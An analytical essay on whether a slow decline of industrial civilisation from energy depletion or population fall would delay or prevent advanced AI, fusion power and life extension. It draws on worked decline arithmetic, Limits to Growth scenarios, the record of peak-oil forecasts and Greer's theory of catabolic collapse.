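# Would a slow decline of industrial civilisation delay advanced AI, fusion power and human enhancement?

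## What does it mean to ask whether decline would leave enough time?

Some writers on energy, population and history expect industrial civilisation to shrink over the coming decades or centuries. They give different causes, including oil that costs more and more to extract, birth rates too low to keep populations steady, and infrastructure that poorer societies cannot afford to repair. Researchers are still developing artificial intelligence that can do most of the intellectual work people do, power stations that run on nuclear fusion, and medicine that slows or reverses ageing. All of these need laboratories, specialised factories, electricity and many trained people, and a shrinking society would have less of each over time. A slow decline might still leave enough time to finish these technologies, but it might also delay them or rule them out.

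People often answer whether decline is coming instead of whether it would leave enough time. In *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed*, a question on the forum LessWrong, a newcomer asked for the odds that energy decline would seriously delay AI or end it. The fullest reply gave no odds and argued at length that the decline need not happen, mainly because renewable sources can replace the fuels that run out. That may well be right, but it doesn't answer the newcomer's question. Someone who puts the chance of decline at one in ten still needs to know what would happen to AI if decline came.

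### A disagreement about research in a poorer world

John Michael Greer, an American author, has argued for years that industrial society has entered a long descent. *De-Industrial Techno-Optimism*, an essay by an admirer of his, accepts most of the premise. As easily extracted petroleum runs out, extraction costs rise until no profit remains, while whole industries and ways of life still depend on cheap fuel. The essayist finds this "hard to refute" but disagrees with Greer about what happens to research.

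According to the essay, Greer thinks that nuclear power, renewables, large language models and space travel all depend on subsidies, and that growing scarcity of raw necessities will "eventually hamstring R&D" in them. A society pays for research out of what it has left after food, heating and repairs, so laboratories can lose their funding while the electricity supply still works. *The singularity* (2008), a post on the blog Resource Insights, made a similar argument earlier, saying that without cheap energy, society could never have put so many people to work on developing new technologies.

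The admirer replies that a society with less energy can start by cutting a great deal of waste. He expects renewables to hold energy use between mid-twentieth-century and early twenty-first-century levels, and he thinks AI will keep improving with that much energy. His main hope is biology, where a language model that helps sift genetic and chemical data could do people much good while using little electricity. But he doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, so he defends a future with useful AI and better medicine, without the more dramatic inventions that other writers expect.

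Neither man attaches a number to the decline or to the research that remains, so it is hard to say who is right. The host of the C-Realm Podcast did roughly compare the date when research would fail with the date when the work would be done, as he recounts in *I’ve Started Saying “The Singularity” Without Irony*. In 2007 he believed that oil shortages had begun to take effect, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil was forecasting human-level AI for the late 2020s. The host saw no hope of institutional research lasting two more decades, so he stopped expecting the AI. Writing in 2026, he says the peak-oil movement was largely right about conventional oil and "catastrophically wrong" about the consequences. His method was reasonable enough, but he was badly wrong about when research would fail.

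### What the terms cover

*Industrial capacity* means what a society can produce and maintain with its energy, machines, skills and supply chains. Energy is the easiest part to count. The physicist Richard Jones, writing around 2008 in *Our faith in technology*, put British energy use at about 20 gigajoules per person per year in 1800 and 175 when he wrote. Making ten tonnes of steel takes more than eight tonnes of oil. Computing depends on energy too, and Google places its data centres near cheap, reliable power, much as aluminium companies do with their smelters. Jones also noted that life expectancy hardly rises with energy use beyond about 110 gigajoules per person. By that measure, Britain could have lost over a third of its energy without obvious harm to health, so a decline large enough to hurt research might not seem catastrophic to the people living through it.

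*Slow decline* is a loss of industrial capacity spread over decades or centuries. Its defenders expect it to be uneven. *The Sloth Economy* describes a run of crises and emergencies "lasting multiple decades", which people now over forty will probably not see end. Greer calls his version "catabolic descent", and *Envisioning the Ecological Future* (Arnsperger and Soltysik Monnet, 2023) treats it as one of three neglected ways to think about the gradual erosion of the present world. *Sudden collapse* means a comparable loss within years. Jones had collapse in mind when he warned that resource shortage or runaway climate change could bring an "abrupt end" to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. After a sudden collapse, whatever researchers have not finished stays unfinished, so there is little to calculate. Slow decline is harder to assess because research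 continues while the means for it shrink.

*Advanced AI* here means AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, including research. Writers set different thresholds for it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's standard, an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do", along with his date of 2029. For the podcaster, the turning point comes when AIs do more of the world's consequential thinking than humans do. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, adds that human-level AI has to be cheap enough to replace the workers who are disappearing. Price matters in a declining economy because it might be able to build a few such systems but not to run many.

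*Fusion power* means electricity from joining light atomic nuclei, in a plant that delivers more energy than it consumes, at a cost somebody will pay. A successful laboratory experiment falls well short of this. Greer points out in *Futurus Interruptus* that a fusion reaction can release more energy than the laser light that set it off while the lasers use far more electricity. He also expects that fusion would be unaffordable even if it worked, but the definition does not assume this.

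The remaining technologies are called *transhumanist*, after the movement that hopes to use technology to take people beyond their present biological limits. Life extension aims to make healthy lives much longer. A reader who replied to Jones described one such programme as constant maintenance, like keeping a vintage car on the road, to add more than a year to life expectancy each year. Human enhancement would raise abilities above the normal range, for instance through brain implants. Brain emulation, or "uploading", would reproduce the workings of a particular brain on a computer. These technologies need such different things from industry that a decline could easily stop one but not another.

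### No effect, delay and permanent loss

The LessWrong question was about AI being "delayed or ended", which are very different outcomes. If decline has *no effect*, a technology arrives when it would have anyway, perhaps because researchers finish before the decline begins. If decline causes a *delay*, the technology arrives later. If it causes *permanent loss*, the technology never arrives, because capacity falls too far and does not recover.

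In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* (2023), Hanson reasoned that if the world economy falls to some fraction of its peak, innovation falls to the same fraction, and he concluded that it would "grind to a halt". A reader objected that this conclusion does not follow, because innovation at 40% of its former rate is slow but has not stopped, and said the title should have been that shrinking economies innovate less. The reader is right about any single year. Over the whole decline, Hanson's case is stronger than the objection allows, because an endless series of shrinking contributions can add up to a finite total, and that total may be too small to produce the technologies in question.

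Even then the loss need not be permanent. Hanson expects innovation to restart once fertility rises again, "plausibly many centuries later". The LessWrong essay *Why safety is not safe* (2009) raises the worse possibility that the present "window of opportunity" closes for good.

### When a technology arrives

In a simplified model, a technology arrives if enough research accumulates before industrial capacity falls below the minimum needed to build it. None of these writers proposed the model in this form.

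Suppose a technology needs thirty more years of research at today's rate, but capacity starts to fall now by 2% a year and research falls in step with it. The first year still yields almost a full year's worth of research. By year 35 capacity has halved, and a calendar year yields only six months' worth. The research is complete after about 46 years, when capacity is at 40% of today's level, so the decline has delayed the technology by about sixteen years.

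If research shrinks by 4% a year, all the research the society ever does adds up to 25 years' worth at today's rate. The work needs 30 years' worth, so the society never finishes it.

The reason is simple. Each year the society loses a fixed fraction of its capacity, and its research that year is proportional to the same capacity. Total capacity lost therefore keeps pace with total research done. If *d* is the yearly rate of decline and *W* the years of work remaining, then

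capacity at completion = 1 − *d* × *W*

as a share of today's. For 2% and thirty years this gives 1 − 0.6, or 40%. Once *d* × *W* reaches 1, the society runs out of capacity before it runs out of work. With thirty years to go, the dividing line lies at a decline of about 3.3% a year.

| Yearly decline | Halving time of capacity | Years to finish the work | Capacity at the finish |
|---|---|---|---|
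| None | – | 30 | 100% |
| 1% | 69 years | 36 | 70% |
| 2% | 35 years | 46 | 40% |
| 3% | 23 years | 77 | 10% |
| 4% | 17 years | Never | – |

The row for 3% shows why the frame needs a minimum capacity. The researchers nominally finish after 77 years, but an industrial base a tenth of today's size may be unable to build what they have designed. The same problem can arise at 2%. If the technology needs half of today's base, capacity drops below that level in year 35, when only 25 of the required 30 years' worth of research is done.

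The example assumes a constant rate of decline, research proportional to capacity, and a known amount of remaining work, all of which are open to doubt.

Of the three, the link between research and capacity is closest to the disagreement between Greer and his admirer. If capacity falls by 2% a year and a hard-pressed society cuts research twice as fast, total research never exceeds 25 years' worth at today's level. The work needs 30, so it fails, even though half the industrial base is still running in year 35. This is Greer's case, in which research ends well before industry does. If the society instead keeps research at today's level, the work finishes on schedule in thirty years, with capacity at 55%. By then, research takes up nearly twice as large a share of capacity, while everything else is getting scarcer. The arithmetic can't show which of these a real society would choose.

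It is also harsh to assume that decline starts today and continues at a constant rate. If capacity holds steady for twenty years and then falls at 4% a year, thirty years of work takes about 33 years, whereas it would never be finished if the same decline started now. The starting date can therefore matter more than the speed. Estimates of when population will start to fall differ widely. Hanson thinks it will peak in about thirty years, whereas the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* (2022), expected it to grow for another eighty and take centuries to drop below today's level. The crises that *The Sloth Economy* describes could shorten the time available, because one bad decade could take capacity below the minimum even if the long-run average decline were mild.

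Nobody knows how much work a technology that does not yet exist will take. Fusion is the standard example. *The singularity* noted in 2008 that, after half a century of research, the latest international project promised commercial power only by the middle of the twenty-first century. Underestimating the work does more damage in a shrinking economy than in a steady one. If a project expected to need thirty years of work at the current rate turns out to need fifty, a steady society finishes twenty years late, while a society declining by 2% a year never finishes.

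The frame also leaves out any effect of the technology on the decline. That omission may be acceptable for fusion power or life extension until they arrive, but it is much riskier for AI, which can speed up research, including research on AI, before it meets anyone's definition of advanced. GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run* presents two results from economic theory. In one, machines take over more and more of innovation, and growth may keep accelerating. In the other, a shrinking population produces ideas more slowly. The worked example covers only the second case. If AI already adds substantially to research while capacity is falling, the thirty years of work could shrink faster than the society does.

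## Would energy depletion bring decline first, and how have such forecasts fared?

People who expect energy depletion to cause a slow decline have named dates more often than those who propose other causes, and several of those dates have passed. They were close to right about conventional oil, the kind that flows from ordinary wells, whose output has not grown since about 2005, but mostly wrong about what would happen next. Hardly any of them estimated how fast industrial capacity would shrink, which matters for AI.

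### From the oil field to the laboratory

The argument starts with oil companies drilling the shallow, rich fields first because those cost least. Later barrels therefore tend to come from deeper, smaller or dirtier fields. Plenty of oil stays in the ground, but less and less of it is cheap to get. Miners face the same problem with metal ores. Greer, in *The Fall and Rise of Peak Oil*, adds that builders use the sand that makes good concrete much faster than natural processes replace it.

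Poorer deposits take more energy to exploit. *Energy return on investment* measures this. It is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy spent to obtain it. According to Greer, American oil companies a century ago spent the equivalent of about one barrel in 300 on drilling, refining and transport, whereas most estimates for today's oil fall between one in 40 and one in 10. If *E* is the return, then

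share of energy left for everything else = 1 − 1/*E*

| Energy return | Spent on getting energy | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |

The top three rows use Greer's figures. A fall in energy return from 300 to 10 leaves society with only about 10% less energy from the same gross output, or roughly 0.1% less each year if spread over a century. That is less alarming than his essay, which describes falling net energy as a "stealth tax" on the whole economy. The 2% annual decline in the earlier worked example was twenty times faster, and even that only delayed the technology.

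The lower rows show why the argument still has some force. Each halving of the return takes up more of the energy supply than the one before. Going from 10 to 5 takes another ten percentage points, and going from 5 to 2.5 takes another twenty. A society could have small losses for a century and then large ones within a few decades, so small losses in the past are little reassurance about the future.

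Greer expects research to fail before industry does, and a simple budget shows how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society spends 10% of its output on getting energy, 60% on food, housing, health and repairs, and 30% on everything else, including laboratories and new factories. If energy's share rises to 20% and people refuse to cut the necessities, the share for everything else falls to 20%. That shifts only a tenth of total output, but research and new industry lose a third of their resources.

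*What is the most rational view of Peak Oil*, a post on LessWrong, describes a faster decline. Once the supply of energy falls, everything that needs energy costs more, starting with fertiliser and food. Businesses fail, unemployment rises, and politicians make vague promises about energy independence. Conditions worsen faster and faster until, "within the near future", the lights start to go out. High prices only do harm in this account, but critics reply that they also fund new sources of energy. Much of the dispute is about how much new energy they can fund.

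### The dates in *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is the best-known attempt to model this process. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with humanity's long-term problems, which had commissioned the work. Their computer model, World3, simulates population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. A larger population has more children after a delay of 15 to 30 years, and investment builds industrial capital, which makes further investment possible. Limits on farmland and resources constrain both.

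In the "business as usual" scenario, industry has to put more and more of its capital into extracting scarce resources. That leaves less for food, health, education and industry's own reinvestment. Industrial output falls, and then population falls too.

The 1972 team presented twelve scenarios and insisted that none was a prediction. In *Update to Limits to Growth*, Herrington (2021) used the model's 2004 version to compare four of them with real data on ten variables, such as population, food per person and industrial output. The last column of the table shows how many variables each scenario matched most closely. Ties count for every scenario involved, so the column adds up to more than ten.

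| Scenario | Main assumption | What ends growth | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Resource depletion, then collapse | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Pollution, then collapse | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Rising cost of technology, then moderate decline | 7 |
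| Stabilised world | The same technology, with a deliberate limit on industrial output | A choice to stop growing, without collapse | 3 |

Herrington concluded that growth would probably halt within about a decade, but she left open whether a collapse would follow. In her summary for the Club of Rome, she explained that she could not separate the two best-fitting scenarios, one ending in collapse and the other in something closer to a soft landing, because they hardly diverge before 2020. Data from the years when all the curves were still rising can't show whether or how they will fall, so citing her work as confirmation that collapse is coming, as people sometimes do, goes too far.

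*The Limits to Growth* claimed that growth would stop before 2100 unless society changed course, and the turning points in its graphs lie after 2000. For decades, some opponents dismissed the book for forecasting that resources would run out by 1990, but Herrington points out that it made no such forecast.

The dates forecast for those turning points are only now arriving. According to an article on the website Resilience, industrial output in the standard run starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) adjusted 35 of the model's parameters to match the last fifty years of data as closely as possible. In their version, industrial output peaks around when the paper was written, and resource depletion causes a general collapse between 2024 and 2030.

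The recalibration cut the model's overall error by 18%, but the best-fitting value for labour force participation was 1.02, which is odd because it implies that slightly more people had jobs than could work. Most of the improvement came from industrial output, pollution and services. The fit for non-renewable resources, whose depletion causes the collapse in this scenario, became slightly worse. Nebel and colleagues also noted that growth in the real index of industrial production had slowed, but the index had not yet begun to fall.

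A contributor to the Seneca Effect, a blog about collapse, tested the new dates in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* by plotting world motor vehicle production over the recalibrated curve. The curve showed a large slump by 2025 at the latest, but vehicle production did not follow it. Vehicles are only one industry, and the stated window runs until 2030, so the comparison is inconclusive evidence against the recalibration.

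For AI, the shape of the decline matters at least as much as its date. The worked example needed a yearly rate of decline, but the people who use World3 say it can't provide one. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak. They add that the relationships in the model hold only while the curves are rising, since a society in trouble would reorganise itself in ways the equations leave out. Herrington likewise says that the steepness of a decline in these scenarios has no predictive value.

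It also cannot show whether a shrinking society would keep inventing. In the comprehensive-technology scenario, the modellers assume technological progress of 4% a year.

### AI before the "petrocollapse"

*Peak oil* is the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and begins to fall. Its theorists often picture production as a bell-shaped curve, named after the American geologist M. King Hubbert. Unlike World3, peak oil gave the depletion argument a single number that anyone could track.

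*Peak Oil Perspective* (2011) is by a teacher who prepared a course on energy in 2004, expecting to find an obvious way forward through solar, wind, nuclear and other sources. He was dismayed by the shortcomings of all of them, and the prospect of a peak in oil made the time available look uncomfortably short.

*Why safety is not safe* warned that the chance to develop advanced technology might not last. In a 2009 comment on the post, a user called asciilifeform argued that nobody would ever build a safe AI unless somebody first cobbled one together as fast as possible, "before petrocollapse". Another commenter asked when this collapse would come, and doubted that the end of oil would be so bad when nuclear, wind, solar and other fossil fuels were available.

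In reply, asciilifeform said that industry needs oil not only for energy but also as a raw material, including for batteries, and that farms need synthetic fertiliser. Asciilifeform thought most of the destruction would come from wars over the last of the oil. The other commenter asked again for a date, adding that "we need numbers", but asciilifeform did not give a year. Elsewhere in the discussion, asciilifeform said that social collapse was likely, "possibly within our lifetimes", and recommended the writings of Dmitry Orlov, an author who forecast the collapse of the United States.

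It was right to press for a date of collapse, because rushing AI at the expense of safety could only make sense if collapse and AI were due at about the same time. Hurrying would have been useless if collapse was ten years away and AI was fifty, and unnecessary if collapse was a century away, but asciilifeform never said when collapse would come.

The argument also assumed that AI would need few resources. In the same thread, asciilifeform thought that a bored teenager with a modern computer might build it, and suspected that the missing insight would fit on a T-shirt. A society could keep that kind of research going through considerable hardship. AI has since come from large companies with large data centres, which are harder to sustain.

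One participant, a doctoral student in sociology, did offer numbers, giving a less than 1% chance that scarce resources would halve real income per person in many wealthy countries within fifty years. That forecast runs until 2059, so it is too early to call it correct, but after seventeen years it has held up much better than the alternative.

Orlov also converted the host of the C-Realm Podcast, whose abandoned hopes for AI came up earlier. In *I've Started Saying "The Singularity" Without Irony*, the host recalls interviewing Orlov in early 2007 and being won over by the claim that conventional oil had peaked in 2005. He took the 2008 financial crisis as proof, and soon stopped raising the singularity with his guests for fear of losing his standing among peak-oil believers. Two people who gave up on slow, careful AI research, or on AI altogether, had therefore taken their timing from Orlov,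 so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What happened to oil

Conventional oil production did peak. The podcaster says it has never exceeded its high of 2005 and 2006, and Greer agrees on the date. But horizontal drilling and fracking, which breaks up shale with high-pressure fluid to release the oil, then opened deposits that most forecasts had left out. Total production rose, and American output, which had reached its conventional peak in 1970, passed its old record.

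Oil prices lead to a similar conclusion. Oil had gone from $20 to $140 a barrel in the six years to 2008, which looked at the time like the start of the decline. In mid-2026, during a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf, the podcaster found Brent crude, the main international benchmark, selling at $91. It had cost $75 in July 2006, or about $123 in 2026 money. Oil was therefore roughly a quarter cheaper in real terms than twenty years earlier, even though there had been no blockade in 2006. Price is a poor measure of how much oil remains underground, since weak demand or a shift to electric cars also lowers it. Still, the lower price is hard to reconcile with the expectation that shortage would have crippled industry by now.

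Greer responds in *The Fall and Rise of Peak Oil* that gross production overstates the usable supply, because extracting shale oil, tar sands and deepwater oil takes so much energy. He puts the peak of total liquid fuels in 2018, though he grants that production might yet pass it. He is right that these sources yield less net energy per barrel. But on his own numbers, even a barrel with an energy return of 10 to 1 passes nine-tenths of its energy to the rest of the economy, so poorer quality reduces the gain from shale without cancelling it.

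Greer is more convincing when he says that he never forecast a sudden collapse. His wing of the movement expected an uneven decline lasting many generations, in which each oil crisis would set off a frantic and temporarily successful search for new fuels. Shale fits that description well, but so would almost anything else. If a shortage and its end both count as confirmation, the record of the last twenty years gives no reason to prefer his forecast to one of no decline at all.

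To his credit, he has also named years. He once forecast an energy crisis for around 2022 and admits that it did not arrive. In his view, the Covid pandemic took its place, causing similar disruption and delaying a crisis by reducing energy use. He now thinks another crisis is possible before 2030 and is fairly certain of one before 2035. The forecast also allows for "some comparable disruption with similar effects". This is a large loophole, because a war that closed a shipping lane could fulfil the forecast while providing little evidence about depletion.

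Greer also says that one working-class wage could support an American family of four in reasonable comfort in 1970 but cannot today, and he blames net energy for part of that change. Even if that comparison is right, losing a tenth of the energy supply over a century is too small a loss to explain most of the change. He would need to show that the rising cost of every other resource adds up to a much larger loss, and he gives no figures for that.

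### The Great Energy Descent

In 2022 a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, revived the argument. *The great energy descent (short version)* (2022) puts the chance of an energy descent, a lasting fall in the energy available to the world, at more than 85% in the coming decades. In this forecast, oil production would start to decline before 2040 and might never again reach its November 2018 level. A long recession would probably follow, since economic output has risen and fallen closely with energy use.

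The post supports the oil forecast with statements from producers. Saudi Arabia had announced that its output would peak in 2027, Russia had said that its output peaked in 2019, and many American energy executives believed that US output had already peaked. Producers' expectations depend on prices and politics as well as geology, and the American record after 1970 shows that a national peak may not be final.

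The post mentions scenarios in which falling energy prevents AI from being developed at all. The writer saw some good in this, because a society with less energy would have fewer means of destroying itself, whether through AI, engineered diseases or extreme climate change. Preventing the descent by any means necessary might therefore not be wise. Earlier, asciilifeform had concluded from much the same premise that developing AI could not wait.

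The post gives the descent a probability of 85% but doesn't make clear what would count as one. It even suggests that forecasters might one day estimate the probability "once precisely defined". The forecast covers both a 5% fall in world energy use followed by a recovery, which would mean little for research, and a 50% fall over forty years, which could be decisive. The forecast is also not yet due, so events up to 2026 can make it look more or less plausible but can't refute it.

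### Can other sources take over in time?

The most detailed case against the depletion forecasts is a long reply to a LessWrong question about AI and energy, *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed*. It focuses on Herrington and *The Limits to Growth*. According to the reply, none of the scenarios allows renewable resources to replace non-renewable ones. Technology in the model only makes a finite stock last longer, so the stock still runs down eventually. That was a reasonable view in 1972, but the reply calls it a denial of reality in the 2020s.

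According to the reply, the world added 632 gigawatts of generating capacity in one recent year, of which 585 were renewable. Three-quarters of the renewable capacity was solar. Solar panels generate nothing at night, so capacity overstates what they deliver, but by the reply's estimate renewables still provided 70 to 80% of the net new electricity. A fifth of new cars that year were electric. China claims it can make about a terawatt of solar panels a year, more than twice what the whole world installed that year.

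Another objection in the same reply is that the old models leave out prices. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it, look for substitutes or change how they live. The economist Robert Solow made this complaint soon after the book appeared. Herrington responds that rising prices have not created the public demand for taxes on scarce resources that Solow expected. Fossil fuels still receive subsidies, which an estimate she cites puts at 6.5% of world GDP. This is a fair point about taxes, but it does not answer the main objection, because solar panels and electric cars have spread despite those subsidies.

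Some people who warned of depletion have changed their minds. Ugo Bardi wrote a book defending *The Limits to Growth* against its critics. *Collapse Revisited*, a post on his blog, sorts ten possible causes of collapse by risk and puts energy supply and resource depletion in the lowest group, well below war and ecosystem breakdown. It says the idea of a peak was correct but too simple, because society extracted more oil while also building renewables. Slower population growth should also help. The post concludes that there is a good chance of avoiding the collapse that the early models suggested, though it does not predict endless growth in energy use.

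*The great energy descent* argues instead, from the same facts, that the alternatives work well on a small scale but will be very hard to extend to everything that fossil fuels now do. The parts for every wind turbine and solar panel travel by truck, ship or plane, and 98% of these vehicles run on oil. Making steel and concrete takes intense heat, which factories mostly get by burning fuel, and plastics are made from oil and gas. Electricity can do some of these jobs only with a considerable loss of efficiency.

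Metals are another worry because ore grades are declining, so each tonne takes more energy to extract, while a renewable system needs more metal than the one it replaces. The post describes a possible spiral in which shortages of energy and metal worsen each other. Recycling helps but never recovers all the metal. *Collapse Revisited* argues that the problem is less serious, because solar power can make do with aluminium and silicon, which are abundant, and engineers can redesign other equipment around common elements.

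The alternatives also take a long time to build. A mine needs 7 to 15 years from exploration to production, a nuclear plant needs 10 to 15, and past transitions from one main source of energy to another took 50 to 70 years. *The Way is Shut* compares the alternatives to emergency exits and argues that naming many exits is no use if nobody has checked that they will open. The post applies this to fusion in particular, since the vast amount of fuel in ordinary water won't help if fusion still doesn't work when the world needs it.

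The reply about speed is the most convincing of these. Oil is used mainly for transport and solar panels produce electricity, so the growth of solar does not directly make up for a falling oil supply. The critic on LessWrong makes this distinction too, and concedes that running a grid entirely on renewables would still be unrealistically hard and expensive in places without plenty of hydroelectric or geothermal power. A fifth of new cars are now electric, but even at that pace, replacing the cars already on the road would take many years, and heavy trucks and ships are harder to replace.

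But the depletion posts tend to overlook a limit on how severe a shortage of oil for transport could become. A commenter on *Why safety is not safe* pointed out in 2009 that chemists can make petrol from water and carbon dioxide if they have enough energy. Another said that the American military was studying how to do this with nuclear power, and that cost was the only obstacle. Synthetic petrol could already compete in many countries if governments exempted it from their taxes on ordinary petrol. It could therefore start to replace oil once oil became expensive enough. That price might be painful, and the plants would take time to build, but this would be far less severe than having no fuel.

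The remaining disagreement is about investment. Dave Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global disasters, discussed the 2022 posts at length with their writer. Denkenberger thinks that once a solution is on the market, the enormous rewards for preventing an energy shortage will ensure that companies expand it. The writer replies that prices can't rise far enough to pay for that because customers stop buying, and some studies find that a recession follows when energy costs reach about 10% of GDP. Investors then lose confidence just when the world most needs new mines and power plants.

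This is a serious argument against technologies that become profitable only when energy is very expensive. It does not apply to solar power, which the LessWrong reply says has been the cheapest daytime electricity in almost every part of the world for the past five to ten years, even without subsidies. The reply also says that the main obstacle to installing it faster is the queue for grid connections, which regulators can shorten. Denkenberger's argument is therefore more convincing for electricity, though the writer may still turn out to be right about shipping, steel and fertiliser.

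### What the missed dates show

The missed dates refute the podcaster's 2007 reasoning and the belief that conventional oil was so central that its peak would quickly bring down everything else, because both depended on timing. Greer's slow descent and the 85% forecast of 2022 have not failed in this way, partly because they allow more time and partly because they are less specific about what should happen when.

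The physical premise of depletion forecasts is also still sound. Deposits are finite, companies use the best ones first, and shale wells will decline too. Somebody who forecast the effects of depletion thirty years too early would still have been right about the cause. A few false alarms don't show that oil can never become a serious constraint.

But the forecasts of a collapse soon after 2005, an energy crisis around 2022 and a slump by 2025 were all too early. If the forecasters had only been imprecise, some of these events should have come sooner than they expected. Errors in the same direction suggest a fault in the method. The most likely one is that forecasters counted known deposits carefully but gave too little weight to how people would respond to rising prices. This is a reason to push back the dates in new forecasts of this kind and lower their probabilities.

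Greer's deadline of 2035 and the 2022 forecast of falling oil production before 2040 both come before the peak in world population, which Hanson expects in about thirty years. If these dates are right, energy would constrain industry before population decline does. Given the record of earlier forecasts and the rapid growth of solar power, depletion alone looks unlikely to cause a lasting fall in industrial capacity before the middle of the century, although a bad decade for transport and heavy industry is quite possible.

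A forecast that correctly identifies the cause of a decline but gets the date wrong can still mislead badly about AI. In the earlier example, delaying a 4% decline by twenty years turned a permanent loss into a short delay. Peak-oil writers in 2007 were wrong by roughly that long, and AI researchers spent those years working with a growing industrial base.

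## How fast did past societies decline, and did invention stop?

The people who work with World3 warn against using its curves to estimate the speed of a decline, so estimates have to come from societies that have already declined. Most of the well-known collapses took between one and five centuries. That is long enough for thirty more years of research, provided that researchers kept roughly their usual share of a shrinking economy. The evidence on whether they would keep that share is mixed.

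### Greer's theory of catabolic collapse

Greer's long descent is based on a theory he wrote down in 2004. He put it online the next year as *How Civilizations Fall* (2005), after several attempts to find a peer-reviewed journal that would consider it. He calls the process catabolic collapse, after catabolism, in which a body breaks down its own tissue.

He describes every society with four quantities. Resources are things it could use but has not used yet, such as unmined ore and fertile soil. Capital is everything already in use, including fields, tools, buildings, workers, institutions and technical knowledge. Production combines the two to make new capital. Waste is whatever has become useless, such as worn-out tools and forgotten information.

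Capital decays even if nobody uses it. Food spoils, roofs leak and skilled workers grow old, so a society has to keep producing just to maintain what it has. If it produces more new capital than it needs for maintenance, it expands, and if it produces less, it contracts. New capital helps to make more capital, so expansion sustains itself for a time. It ends when resources run short or when maintenance needs catch up with production, since all capital decays but only some of it is productive.

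Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society has 1,000 units of capital and loses 5% of it a year to decay. It has to produce 50 units a year to replace what it loses, but production drops to 40, and capital starts to shrink. If the soil and forests still yield as much as before, production then stays fairly steady. Once capital is down to 800 units, only 40 decay each year, which production can replace, so the shrinking stops. Greer calls this kind of self-limiting decline a *maintenance crisis*.

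A *depletion crisis* starts in the same way, but the society has also been using up its best mines and soils. It needs more and more capital to get the same output from what remains, while its capital is shrinking. By the time capital reaches 800 units, production may be down to 25, so the yearly shortfall has grown from 10 units to 15. The larger shortfall shrinks capital faster, which lowers production further, and this can continue until most of the capital has gone.

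Imperial China is Greer's main example of maintenance crises. Dynasties built canals, flood defences and a central government that they could not maintain, and then lost them along with much of the population. But Chinese farming used renewable soil and muscle power, so the next dynasty could start again. The lowland Maya are close to the other extreme because, on the account Greer follows, they wore out their poor soils while still building monuments that needed upkeep and produced nothing.

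Even a society in a depletion crisis can avoid complete collapse by giving up whatever is expensive and unproductive. When the Roman Empire split, the western half had a third of the eastern half's revenue and more than twice as much northern frontier to defend. Greer thinks the East in effect got rid of a liability, and it lasted almost a thousand years longer than the West. It is unclear whether a government in trouble would also stop funding its laboratories.

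Greer's theory can't show whether invention stops when a society declines. It counts scientists as capital and discoveries not yet made as resources, but it treats all capital as one quantity, which Greer admits is a "radical oversimplification". It therefore doesn't distinguish a 10% loss of capital that empties villas from one that empties laboratories.

Greer also assumes that the search for substitutes brings diminishing returns, so that a society can eventually use only what nature replenishes. But that includes sunlight, which arrives in enormous amounts every day. In his terms, a society that ran mainly on solar power would be more likely to have a maintenance crisis than a depletion crisis, at least if it could recycle or replace its scarcer metals.

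### How long did past collapses take?

Greer was partly replying to the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, whose book *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) contains the best-known general theory of collapse. Tainter thinks societies solve problems by becoming more complex, with more officials, specialists and infrastructure. Florian Jehn, who surveys collapse research on the blog Existential Crunch, gives the example of sewers, which keep filth off the streets but which somebody has to monitor, repair and extend for ever. Early additions bring large benefits, but later ones take more resources and bring less, until the society can no longer maintain what it has built up. Tainter expects the collapse itself to take "no more than a few decades".

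Greer objects that Tainter's own examples took much longer. The table uses Greer's durations, which are based on dates in Tainter's book. The last two columns apply the earlier worked example, in which a technology needs thirty more years of research at today's rate. They assume that each society lost 90% of its capacity at a constant rate. This is a guess, because nobody has measured the loss.

| Society | Time to collapse | Yearly decline | Years to finish the work |
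|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval Mesopotamia | 550 years | 0.4% | 32 |
| Western Roman Empire | 310 years | 0.7% | 34 |
| Minoan Crete | 300 years | 0.8% | 34 |
| Western Chou empire, China | 163 years | 1.4% | 39 |
| Mycenaean Greece | 150 years | 1.5% | 40 |
| Lowland Maya | 150 years | 1.5% | 40 |
| Hittite Empire | 100 years | 2.3% | 51 |
| Tainter's "few decades", taken as three | 30 years | 7.4% | Never |

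A society declining at any of the historical rates still finishes the research, four years late at the Roman rate and twenty-one years late at the Hittite rate. But if it collapses in only three decades, it never does more than about thirteen years' worth of research.

Much of the disagreement depends on the start date chosen. Greer dates the Roman collapse from the first major breakdown, in 166 CE, to the end of the western empire in 476. One could instead start in 395, when the emperor Theodosius died and the two halves of the empire were already separate states in practice. The collapse then takes 81 years, capacity falls by 2.8% a year, and the thirty years of work take 67 years. Both dates are defensible. Jehn says that researchers have no agreed definition of collapse, although nearly all of them count the end of the Roman Empire as one. According to *A dynamic network model of societal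 complexity and resilience* (2021), which turns Tainter's theory into a simulation, there is little evidence on how the complexity of real societies changes over time.

Greer is more persuasive about the shape of the decline. Each crisis in the Roman west destroyed part of the existing order and left a simpler one that lasted until the next crisis. In a decline like this, the date of the next crisis can matter more than the average rate. Suppose capacity falls by 30% every fifty years, which is close to the Roman average in the table. Work that takes researchers thirty years at current capacity would finish on time if the next fall were fifty years away, but would take 43 years if it came tomorrow.

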